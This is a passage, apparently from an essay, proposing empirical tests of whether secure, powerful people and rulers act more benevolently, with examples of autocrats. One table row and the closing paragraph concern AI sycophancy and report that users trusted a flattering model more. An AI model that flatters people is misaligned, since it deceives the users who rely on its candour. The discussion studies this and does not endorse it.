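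| Experiments that give leaders more followers while keeping the gain to the leader and the loss to each follower the same | Leaders do no more harm | Leaders do more harm as their power grows |
| Anonymous giving by people who become much richer by chance | They give a larger share to strangers | They give a smaller share, or favour their own group |
| People with great inherited wealth and little to fear, followed for decades | They become more considerate than similar people with less security | They become more self-absorbed or more concerned with status |
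| Powerful people who can choose between a candid AI and a flattering one | They keep the candid one and sometimes change their minds | They switch to the flattering one |

The evidence is mixed on whether rulers are generous when generosity costs them little. Obiang has neglected basic services in Equatorial Guinea, while Kuwaiti and Qatari citizens enjoy state benefits. Property is safer under long-serving autocrats, but this could simply reflect patience, so it is weak evidence on whether security improves a ruler's character.

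The choice between candid and flattering AI would be the easiest to study now. In experiments, ordinary users trusted a flattering model more after talking to it. That is a bad sign for Herd's ruler, but unlike the ruler, those users had no critics calling them tyrants and had not had centuries to tire of praise.
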